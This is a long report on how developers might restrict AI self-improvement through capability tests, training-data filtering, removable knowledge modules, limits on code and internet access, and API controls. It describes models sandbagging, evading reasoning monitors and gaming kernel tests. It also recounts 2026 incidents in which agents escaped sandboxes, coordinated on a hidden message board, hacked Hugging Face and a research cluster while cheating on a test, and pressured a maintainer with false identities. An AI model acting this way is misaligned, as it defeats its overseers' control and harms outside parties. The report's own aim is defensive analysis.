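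Outsiders could repeat some of the self-improvement tests fairly easily, because NanoGPT, PostTrainBench and MLE-Bench have public versions. The debugging test uses confidential experiments and KernelGen uses OpenAI's own chips, so outside evaluators would have to work inside the company to run them. Outside evaluators could also help decide where to set the threshold, which may affect the rating more than a few points on any test would.

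### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra could already underperform on purpose without being detected. The evidence for this comes mostly from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it shows that the model can do this but not that it tends to do so without being told.

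Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes a model look less capable than it is. It could hide how far Astra is above the High threshold, or make a model that belongs at High look safe, but it can't account for Astra's High rating. thezvi suspects that Astra sandbagged in the biological tests, mainly because the results were uneven. They could also be uneven because the evaluators measured different skills.

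A high score on a self-improvement test could also reflect skill at passing tests rather than an ability to self-improve. For example, a model that works out how a kernel test measures speed can write a program that is fast only under those conditions, as the self-rewriting agent AIDE² often did. Checking the program inside a real training run would catch many of these cases, but it would not reveal a model that deliberately underperforms.

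One way to look for sandbagging is to compare test results with ordinary work. OpenAI has logs of real failed experiments and could check how often Astra found the cause when researchers asked for help with a live project. If it did much better there than on similar test problems, the test score would be suspect. The comparison would work only if the model couldn't tell the two apart, or had no reason to hold back on live projects.

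### Experience from daily use

Daily use can also show benefits that tests miss. thezvi considers OpenAI's five tests too few to give a good picture by themselves, but good enough when combined with the staff's overall experience of the model. A test usually follows one agent through one task, but Help Net Security reports that a growing number of OpenAI's researchers run four or more agents at once. Whether this helps depends on how quickly a researcher can check their results, which a single-agent test can't measure.

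In this case, OpenAI's experience roughly agrees with the tests. Its staff use agents mostly for building and experimenting and rarely for high-level planning, as one would expect a company to use a good research engineer, and this fits High much better than Critical.

Experience is hard to turn into a rating because people are poor judges of how much faster AI makes them. A trial comparing a new model with the previous one, instead of with no AI, could help. The company could randomly assign some projects to GPT-6.2 Astra and others to its predecessor for a month, then compare how many reached a result that other researchers could repeat. Staff would probably object less than they did to METR's trial, since nobody would have to work without an agent.

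Such a trial would measure only the latest improvement, but OpenAI defines High relative to how people worked in 2024, so the company would have to run a trial for each generation and multiply the gains. For example, four successive gains of 20% would make researchers about 2.1 times as productive. Errors would multiply too, and if each true gain were only 10%, the total would be less than 1.5-fold. Even careful trials could therefore leave a model's rating in doubt.

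## Restricting training data: evidence from filtering experiments

The safeguards in company policies apply to models that can already speed up AI research. A developer could also try to keep a model from learning to do this by leaving material out of its training data. It could leave out code in general, papers, textbooks and forum posts about training models, or records of agents at work, which show each command an agent ran, the result, and what the agent did next. The main filtering experiments removed material about biology, medicine or weapons, so conclusions about AI research rest partly on analogy.

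### From classifier to retrained model

Filtering starts with a classifier, a program that scores each document for unwanted content. The developer removes every document that scores above a threshold and pretrains a new model on the rest. A lower threshold removes more of the unwanted text but also more harmless text.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes filtering experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results, because every test requires training a new model. A cheaper alternative is unlearning, which trains a finished model to suppress unwanted knowledge, but that knowledge usually returns within a few hundred steps of further training.

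In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights. A language model compiled a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 biology documents. The strong filter kept the roughly 92% of pretraining documents that contained fewer than two of these terms and removed the rest. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the last stage of training to a second classifier, which restored nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

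### Results for dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a second version, which scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

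The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times what the best safeguards applied after training could withstand. But this was only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, and each attack took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain, since WMDP's data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

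Anthropic's results were weaker. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on questions about them fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. As guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

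The drop is larger than the measurement error, but the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, and the filtered one kept two-thirds of it. The study also shows that a classifier can do well in testing and still fail to improve the filtering of real training data. Of the classifiers Chen and colleagues scored, one based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at recognising dangerous documents that a model had written for the test. When they added it as a second filter for real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

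Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from the training data while keeping biology. This is closer to the problem of removing AI research while keeping programming. They filtered individual tokens, so a news story could lose a sentence about a skin disease and keep the rest. Their largest model ended up no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, leaving a model that matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

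| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion weights | "Medium"; no figure given | 61 million to 1.8 billion weights |
| Share removed | 8.4% of pretraining documents; 5% or 9.4% in the last stage | Not given | 3% to 50% of tokens in a test of different thresholds |
| Target knowledge | At chance when each answer was scored separately | A third of the advantage over chance lost | Near chance on two medical exams |
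| Other abilities | No loss found | No significant loss at the chosen threshold | Slight loss in biology, none in other subjects |
| Later fine-tuning | Resisted 305 million tokens | Not tested | Recovery took 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |

Filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford trained larger models, but their largest was tiny by frontier standards. They warn that the trend could reverse if much more capable models can learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

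### Why AI research is harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Some knowledge of AI research consists of such facts, for instance which settings keep reinforcement learning stable. A filter could probably keep a model from learning many of them.

Most of the work in a small post-training run requires general skills, such as writing Python, cleaning data, reading error logs and telling a real gain from noise. A model can learn these from almost any scientific or commercial programming. The mathematics also overlaps with other fields. For example, a physics tutorial on curve fitting may explain gradient descent, which training scripts use to change a model's weights. To keep the method out of the training data, the classifier would have to remove every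 text of this kind, which would make the model worse at physics.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem for cybersecurity, where attack and defence use much of the same knowledge. AI research and ordinary software work probably overlap even more. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that limiting capabilities can conflict with commercial goals, and gives the example of coding ability, which is both valuable and open to misuse.

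Filters also have to be very accurate. Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. They note that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. Explanations of how to train neural networks are similarly scattered across the web in programming questions, product manuals and news stories.

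The high cost of fine-tuning data may protect against biological weapons, but it would do little to stop someone from restoring a model's knowledge of AI research. Anyone could download papers, textbooks and training code for free, or start from an existing open-weight model whose training data was not filtered.

Trial and error could also replace some of the missing knowledge. In the Anthropic fellows' study of ten alignment failures, agents made around 150 scored attempts at each problem. An agent that didn't know a good learning rate could find one this way, as long as it had chips and a reliable score, so a filter would mostly slow it down. Ignorance of the field might be a bigger obstacle when the agent has to choose a research question, because it would have no score to guide that choice.

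Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a company had filtered its data. In a Fortune article (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, called the companies "incredibly secretive" about such work. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

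### Looking up what was removed

In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering removed facts from the models but not their ability to understand a passage and use the information in it. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on biology abstracts from the kind of material they had filtered out. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

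Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material, made the model much worse at using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either method alone. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstracts, all the defences failed.

This test was easy by design, because the abstract contained the answer and a non-expert could find it. Research usually requires combining many sources and noticing when they disagree, which the test didn't measure. Some of the training experiments described earlier come closer to that kind of work. Written procedures from experienced engineers made a weak model better at post-training, and TrainExplorer's planning agent relied on a library of papers. Instructions in the prompt can therefore supply at least some of the research knowledge a model lacks.

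O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool adds little, because a person who can give it the tool could also search directly. This may be true for someone looking for a dangerous fact, but it doesn't apply to automated research, where the agent is meant to do the reading. Blocking web access would keep the agent from finding filtered material this way, but only while the block held.

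O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models become more capable. His experiments support the prediction that filtering will work at first, but the later failure is a judgement about models far stronger than the ones he trained.

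### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering training data removes an ability for all of a model's users, including the developer's own staff. Newer methods try to store the relevant knowledge in one part of the model, so that the developer can switch it off for some users and leave it on for others.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to every layer of a model. The output of a layer's modules is

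h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the shared core, the other Eᵢ are modules for particular subjects, and mᵢ is 1 if a module is on and 0 if it is off. Their main experiment had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. On a virology text, training always updated the virology module but updated the shared weights only half the time. Most of what was specific to virology therefore ended up in its module. Deleting the module removed the knowledge about as well as filtering, and one training run produced a model with 16 possible combinations of subjects.

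The method, called GRAM, did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. With half of the data unlabelled, the GRAM model without its modules still predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The figure for filtering was 85%. Neither figure is close to zero, partly because a small model's early progress on any subject comes mostly from learning ordinary language.

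*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a related method for removing biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. The method balanced removing biology and keeping other knowledge better than two data filters did. The weaker filter dropped only biology articles, while the stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science.

The Lisp module is the closest of these to AI research. Roland and colleagues chose Lisp to represent a rare or private codebase, and a company could try to confine its training code to a module in the same way. But Lisp looks quite different from the Python and other common languages in the core data, whereas code for training models looks much like other Python. The fine-tuning attacks also used only about 0.5 million tokens, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

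Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. It also says that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Nobody has tested how well the separation survives post-training. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a question on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model that keeps learning after release could work out the missing knowledge.

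Even a perfect module would mainly restrict outsiders. A company that wanted AI to help build its next model would leave the AI research module on for its own researchers, who do most of the work on frontier successors. Anyone who stole the complete weights would also have the module.

### The cost of leaving out code

Withholding code from training data would affect far more than a model's ability to do AI research. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) reports an early experiment in which a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained partly on code beat a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on ordinary text at a set of reasoning tasks. Most of the tasks were unrelated to programming. A developer that left out code might therefore need a model more than five times as large to get the same reasoning performance, if a larger model could match it at all.

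The survey *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* (2024) attributes such gains to the structure of code, which breaks a problem into explicit steps. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) notes that researchers had speculated about code's role by comparing successive GPT-3 models. Some early evidence was therefore only suggestive, because those models also differed in other ways. Later studies varied the share of code directly.

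*Introducing talkie* describes a more recent model with 13 billion weights, pretrained on text from before 1931 and so without any modern code. The model solved some short Python problems when its developers included other Python functions in the prompt as examples and allowed up to 100 attempts at each problem. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing the plus sign to a minus.

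Another version of the model learned from 100,000 records of agents repairing software. According to *talkie-1930-coder*, it solved 4.5% of 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, or about 20. According to Featherless' *talkie-web-coder*, a twin pretrained on modern web pages and fine-tuned on similar records solved 5.75%. Given margins of error of about 0.7 and 1.0 points, the difference is too small to show that modern pretraining helped. If no modern text slipped into the first model's pretraining, agent records can evidently teach some programming to a model that has never seen any.

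But both scores are very low, and ordinary web pages contain much less code than the data behind leading coding models. A small modern Qwen model, with 4 billion weights, scored 4.0% on a version of the same benchmark before any such fine-tuning. The models differ in much besides code, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that fine-tuning can't easily replace what a modern model learns in pretraining. Leaving out code would probably slow the development of successors, but would also make the model worse at much of the work customers pay for.

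### Agent records and model-made data

Agent records are a narrower category to filter than code, but training on 400,000 of them raised the Qwen model's score from 4.0% to 26.8%, according to *mini-coder-1.7b*. Withholding them would leave most other abilities intact, so it should harm ordinary users much less than removing code would.

Developers can partly replace agent records with reinforcement learning, though. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent trained from Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning alone. The agent solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified problems on a single attempt. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) reports 59.4% for a model of the same family and size fine-tuned on agent records. The tests may have differed in other ways, but the results suggest that withholding records would slow developers rather than stop them.

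People can also pass on what the records contain. Dettmers (2026) downloaded records from frontier models to learn how to build an open coding agent, and found that all the closed models used the same workflow to fix bugs, one that closely resembles what people do. Once someone has written that workflow into a scaffold, a model can follow it without having trained on the records.

*mini-coder* reports that a larger model, Qwen 3 Coder 30B, produced all 400,000 records, about 5.5 billion tokens, by working through software problems. This is evidence that limits on human-written data need not slow successors much. The model that produces the data can even be weaker than the one trained on it, as when Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early Claude Opus 4.8.

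Other results suggest that model-generated data has limits and can have unintended effects. The small Qwen model still scored below its teacher's 33.2%. Athanor's agents gained little at first from training their model on its own best answers. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology documents with false information, hoping to make their model's ignorance more durable. Training on these documents often raised the model's score on dangerous questions instead, perhaps by teaching it to guess better.

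Repeated training on generated text could also lose rare knowledge. Suppose a technique appears in one of every 100,000 documents a model writes, and its successor trains on 100,000 of them. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the technique, in which case neither the successor nor any later model trained only on the successor's outputs would learn it. Developers can reduce the loss by keeping human text in the mixture and checking what the models write.

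A model's work is easiest to check in code and mathematics. A model can attempt thousands of software repairs, and a test program can discard the failures, so a shortage of human examples should matter least in these fields. The practice problems still need working software to start from, much of which people wrote. Generated records are less useful for teaching research judgement, which no program can reliably check. Records of good human decisions would be more useful, and AI companies hold many of them privately. A developer that wanted to slow its models' progress towards running research alone could keep those records, and its agents' research logs, out of training. This would affect ordinary users much less than removing code would, but no public experiment has measured how much it would slow a successor's progress.

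## Restricting code, tools and internet access: evidence from tests and incidents

An agent that knows how to train a model still needs access to the resources to do it. Developers can limit that access by deciding whether the agent may run code, reach the internet, see the company's training code and weights, or use large amounts of computing power. They can grant each permission separately. For example, an agent can run programs on a machine with no internet connection, or read training code without being able to start a training job.

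### The access each kind of change requires

The entries below follow from the experiments described earlier and from how each job works.

| Target of change | Running code | Internet | Developer's code and weights | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | To test the new version | Only if the tasks involve the web | The scaffold's own code, but no weights | Enough to run the agent many times |
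| Weights, by post-training | To prepare data, train and test | To fetch a model and data, unless someone supplies them | Neither for an open-weight model; both for the developer's own | One chip for ten hours in PostTrainBench; 32 chips for 104 hours in Athanor |
| Training code | To time it and compare outputs | Rarely | The code, and often a model to test it on | One chip for a small test, many more to confirm a gain at scale |
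| New frontier model | To run and repair the training job | To collect fresh data, but not for the training itself | All the training code, but not necessarily older weights | Thousands of chips for weeks or months |

An agent that can't run code can only hand its scripts to a person to run. Internet access is easier to replace than code execution, because a company can keep its own copies of the software packages, papers and data that agents use most. A company can also let an agent train a model without letting it copy the model, because the company's software can load the weights into an approved job without the agent handling the file.

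### Tests of self-replication

The simplest system an agent could set up without permission is a copy of itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses a benchmark called RepliBench to measure the skills this would take. Its 20 tests cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, copying the model onto new machines and keeping it running there. In one task the agent must buy computing power from a cloud provider, and in another it must pass the identity checks for a financial service.

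AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but had trouble copying a model onto new machines and keeping access to them. AISI thought these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence of any model trying to replicate unprompted, but it made both judgements before the models of 2026 came out.

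An average of 60% also overstates the chance of completing the whole sequence. A model that has a 90% chance of passing each of two early stages and a 30% chance of passing each of two late ones averages 60%, but it would complete all four only about 7% of the time. More attempts would improve the odds but also give people more chances to notice.

A perfect copy of a model is no better than the original. The agent can also tell when it has finished copying by checking that the files match and that the copy responds. Building a better model takes far more memory than running one, and the agent must find good data, run many experiments and distinguish real gains from chance. RepliBench doesn't test whether an agent can do any of this. Copies could still matter for bootstrapping if they had enough chips to do research unobserved by their developer, but a high RepliBench score wouldn't show that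 the research would make progress.

### Four incidents in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested whether limits on access hold. None of the agents involved is known to have built a successor. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's own disclosure and AISI's *Incident Report*. The last row comes from a September report by Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for download.

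| Incident | Intended access | What agents reached | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | No internet and, in most cases, no contact between agents; an internal service supplied software packages | Each other, the internet, Hugging Face's servers and an OpenAI research cluster | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, paused training |
| Anthropic, April to July, disclosed on 30 July | Isolated, fictional networks | Real systems at three organisations | Cyber evaluations stopped, some training paused, tighter security |
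| AISI, 25 to 28 July | Open internet, for downloading tools | Real people and a public software project | Narrower network access, live monitoring, a justification for any internet access |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A training run with limits on internet access | An outside chatbot | Run stopped, followed by a broader pause |

OpenAI's limits on its agents failed over more than two months. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a file it lacked, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. One team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a service outage in early July didn't know about it. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its cyber tests, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private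 data. By the time an alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, agents also had administrator access to a cluster that supported its research.

The agents attacked another company while looking for answers to a test, but this did not raise their scores. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. Most of the agents had already obtained an answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it.

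Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, sent researchers to OpenAI to study the attack. Their joint report focuses on how the agents used a secret message board to coordinate it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the first failures in May and most of the week in which agents gained access to OpenAI's own cluster. The omitted events are the most important for the question of successor systems because they concern the infrastructure that OpenAI uses to train and test new models.

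OpenAI wasn't running the monitors on these tests that it used on many of its training runs. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing about this incident, and a new kind of misbehaviour could be harder to catch.

The agents may also have unintentionally influenced a later version of their model. During a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, they increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the resulting model more likely to behave similarly in the cyber tests. If a limit fails during training, the model can learn that getting around limits is rewarded.

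Anthropic's case began when a contractor, Irregular, accidentally gave the models internet access, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*. Irregular made the same mistake with some of OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the three breaches by reviewing 141,006 runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The three models involved each reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

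Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. But many of the runs may have had no internet access, so the rate among runs in which the limit on access had failed could be much higher. Anthropic had kept the tests on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so an error in the internet settings didn't bring the models closer to the code and weights needed for a successor.

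AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and tested without the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on a person being alert.

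Anthropic's Mythos 5 broke the rules in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35. These aren't reliable rates for the two models, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed, though agents broke the rules in some runs with correct prompts too. No agent tried to leave the isolated machine, so the incident doesn't show that the isolation would have withstood an attempt.

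AISI's security team discovered the incident three days after the first unauthorised action and contained it within an hour. Obsolete praises the thoroughness of AISI's account but asks why, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI was running such tests without better live monitoring. AISI says it was too slow to revisit its policy on internet access as models improved.

Agents allowed to look things up online can use that access in unexpected ways. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task was to retrieve information from the web, but they also used the board to communicate with each other.

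In September, even after OpenAI had tightened its controls, an agent in a training run got past limits on internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. This is a security problem, and it can also undermine the training. If a model can get answers from another system, training rewards it for asking instead of working them out, and its score no longer measures what it can do alone. OpenAI had found the problem, stopped the run and disclosed the incident by 25 September. In the earlier incident, nearly eight weeks passed between the first unintended internet access and the alert that exposed the attack.

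### The pauses and what has resumed

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It moved staff to security and alignment work and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI now requires agents to run unchecked code on more isolated machines. It also requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

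OpenAI placed Astra, then unreleased, under stricter rules because of its cyber abilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, the rules included isolated testing, restricted network and tool access, and stronger protection of the model's weights. OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that didn't comply.

OpenAI says the limits on Astra-class training set back frontier research significantly but gives no figure. Its usage data show that most of the chips freed by the limits went to other models, so the limits partly redirected research instead of stopping it. Some work was resuming by 26 August, and OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* reports that the largest run restarted two days later.

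OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some training. According to Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the pause applied only to higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and lasted several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause, in September, went further and stopped all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Press Trust of India links this pause to the event of 20 September, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both may have contributed.

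Days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Earlier measures had restricted what agents could reach, but OpenAI judged this model too likely to ignore such restrictions.

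Tool use has since resumed at least in part. In October, OpenAI measured how well its agents did on research tasks, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra after tests in which the model had to write and run code. Some of the paused training may still be on hold. The release suggests that shelving GPT-6.1 left OpenAI's customers waiting weeks rather than years for a new model, although GPT-6.2 might have arrived in November anyway.

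### Research agents as insiders

Sarma and colleagues compare research agents to insiders, which helps explain why ordinary security measures may not be enough. A laboratory can't keep its research agents away from valuable code and data, because that is what they work on. It has to make sure that one agent can't do much damage and that others would notice if it tried.

Companies often require a second person to approve employees' sensitive actions. The July incident shows why a second agent is a poor substitute for that person. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that its instructions didn't cover this. Another agent, which had no authority over it, told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

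Other agents refused to take part after reading the messages, and one group rejected a proposal to email the owner of a data set. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them. But copies of one model can share the same weakness, so an approval is more reliable if it comes from a person or from a separate program that other agents can't write to.

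An agent could also corrupt successors without taking anything, for instance by changing a few lines in a shared library of training code. None of the four incidents showed whether a company would catch this. Unusual data flow exposed AISI's incident and unusual requests exposed OpenAI's, but a bad change to approved code might produce neither.

### How much access research needs

The main objection to such limits is that they remove what automated research depends on. An agent needs to run code to test an idea, see the training code to improve it, and use chips to find out whether the improvement is real. If a company takes these away, the agent can only suggest changes for people to carry out.

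Athanor's four agents started 500 training and testing jobs in 104 hours. If a person had spent five minutes approving each one, the approvals would have taken about 42 hours, and agents would often have waited overnight for an answer. Approving every job by hand would be impossible with tens of thousands of agents working at once, as at Anthropic.

Obsolete gives a deeper reason to expect safety to conflict with usefulness for research. Companies use reinforcement learning to make models better at completing tasks, and the same training can teach them to cheat. A good research agent keeps trying after its first ideas fail. In July, agents that spent more effort on reasoning were more likely to find and use the forbidden message board, and some pursued riskier plans the longer they worked. Training an agent to give up at the first obstacle would make it safer but useless for research.

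The objection is strongest against blanket bans. Most research tasks need much less access than the agents in these incidents obtained. An agent that speeds up a training routine needs that routine, a chip and a timer, but not the open internet, other teams' passwords or administrator rights on a cluster. TrainExplorer's planning agent drew its ideas from a fixed library of papers, which a company could store locally. Agents could also be free to start any job within a set budget of chips and need a person's approval only for larger ones, including every frontier run.

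Companies can also let agents monitor training runs by giving them permission to read logs but not to launch or change runs. OpenAI's agents are much more reliable at monitoring runs than at launching them, so a company today would lose less by withholding permission to launch or change runs than by withholding permission to read logs. The loss from withholding launch permission will grow as agents get better at launching runs.

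Some limits even improve the research. A successor's score is meaningful only if the agents that build it can't access the answers. The AIDE² and Athanor experiments both withheld some test data from their agents, which made the measured gains easier to trust. The July agents used large amounts of computing power on cheating, from which OpenAI learned nothing about how well they could solve the problems.

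Narrow permissions can still fail. OpenAI's July sandboxes had a narrow exception for the service that supplied software packages, but previously unknown faults in that service gave agents a way out. Every exception depends on software that may have faults, and these agents were good at finding such faults. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the researchers who studied the attack think better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents as agents improve.

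OpenAI's own tests give some support to combining several measures. Running its models with ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during the cyber test by a factor of more than 100. The company designed this test after the incident, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. Even a hundredfold drop leaves some risk when thousands of agents run every day. If one run in 1,000 led to a break-in without these measures, 30,000 runs would produce about 30 break-ins without them and 0.3 with them.

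The case for narrow permissions is therefore strong for the smaller jobs in the table, where a company can supply the few things an agent needs. The conflict is much harder to avoid in frontier training. An agent that manages such a run without people must be able to change code, restart jobs and move large amounts of data, and those powers would also let it corrupt the successor. A company can limit the harm by having people approve each major change, but it then gives up part of the autonomy it wanted.

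### Outside a company's control

A developer's access limits cover only the systems it runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model and public training code, then run an agent on their own machines with whatever permissions they like. AISI points out that they can also cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring. If a weakness is found later, the developer can't fix it in copies that others host.

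AISI found that the leading open models trail closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to a newsletter by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. If the abilities that make a good research agent spread at a similar speed, a leading company's restrictions would delay outsiders by less than a year. Many of them would start without isolating or monitoring their agents.

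The main thing outsiders lack is the computing power to pretrain a frontier model. Companies that own chips or rent them out can refuse a large job or ask who is behind it, no matter which model the customer uses or where its weights came from.

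## Restricting API access: evidence from distillation and staged release

Most outsiders use frontier models through an API, so the provider sees every request and can refuse it. Outsiders can use an API to help build successors by renting an agent to do the engineering, or by collecting a model's outputs and training their own model on them.

AI companies have paid to use their competitors' agents. In 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to develop competing products. Anthropic did so shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, too late to change much about that model. In their September 2026 advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale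 Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that the Chinese company MiniMax had used Claude Code to write and refine its own software.

Providers will find this kind of use hard to stop. Repairing a data pipeline for a language model looks much like repairing one for a bank, and a team of engineers doesn't need to send an unusual number of requests. Outsiders also have alternatives. For example, TrainExplorer beat OpenAI's agent on PostTrainBench using a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

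### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at repairing software. The developer writes thousands of prompts, each containing a broken program, and sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher. It runs the teacher's repairs and discards any that fail their tests. Then it trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining responses token by token, using the same loss as other fine-tuning on worked examples. Finally, it tests the student and writes more prompts like the ones the student still gets wrong.

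A company that owns the teacher can pass on more than text. At each position k, the teacher gives every possible next token v a probability p_T(v), and the student can learn to match all of them with the loss

L = −Σₖ Σᵥ p_T(v | context k) log p_S(v | context k)

where p_S is the student's probability. An outsider usually receives only the token the teacher picked, which is a single sample from p_T. The outsider therefore needs more examples to learn the same thing.

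Final answers alone are poor training material for hard problems. The answer to a competition problem may be one number, which a student model trained only on answers has to predict directly from the question. A written solution splits that step into thousands of small predictions, and may also show the teacher model backtracking after a mistake.

Records of tool use also show how an agent reached its result, including which files it opened, which test failed and what it tried next, while a finished patch shows only which lines changed. Providers can hide a model's reasoning, but they can't easily hide its commands from a customer who runs the tools on their own computer.

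### From Alpaca to DeepSeek-R1

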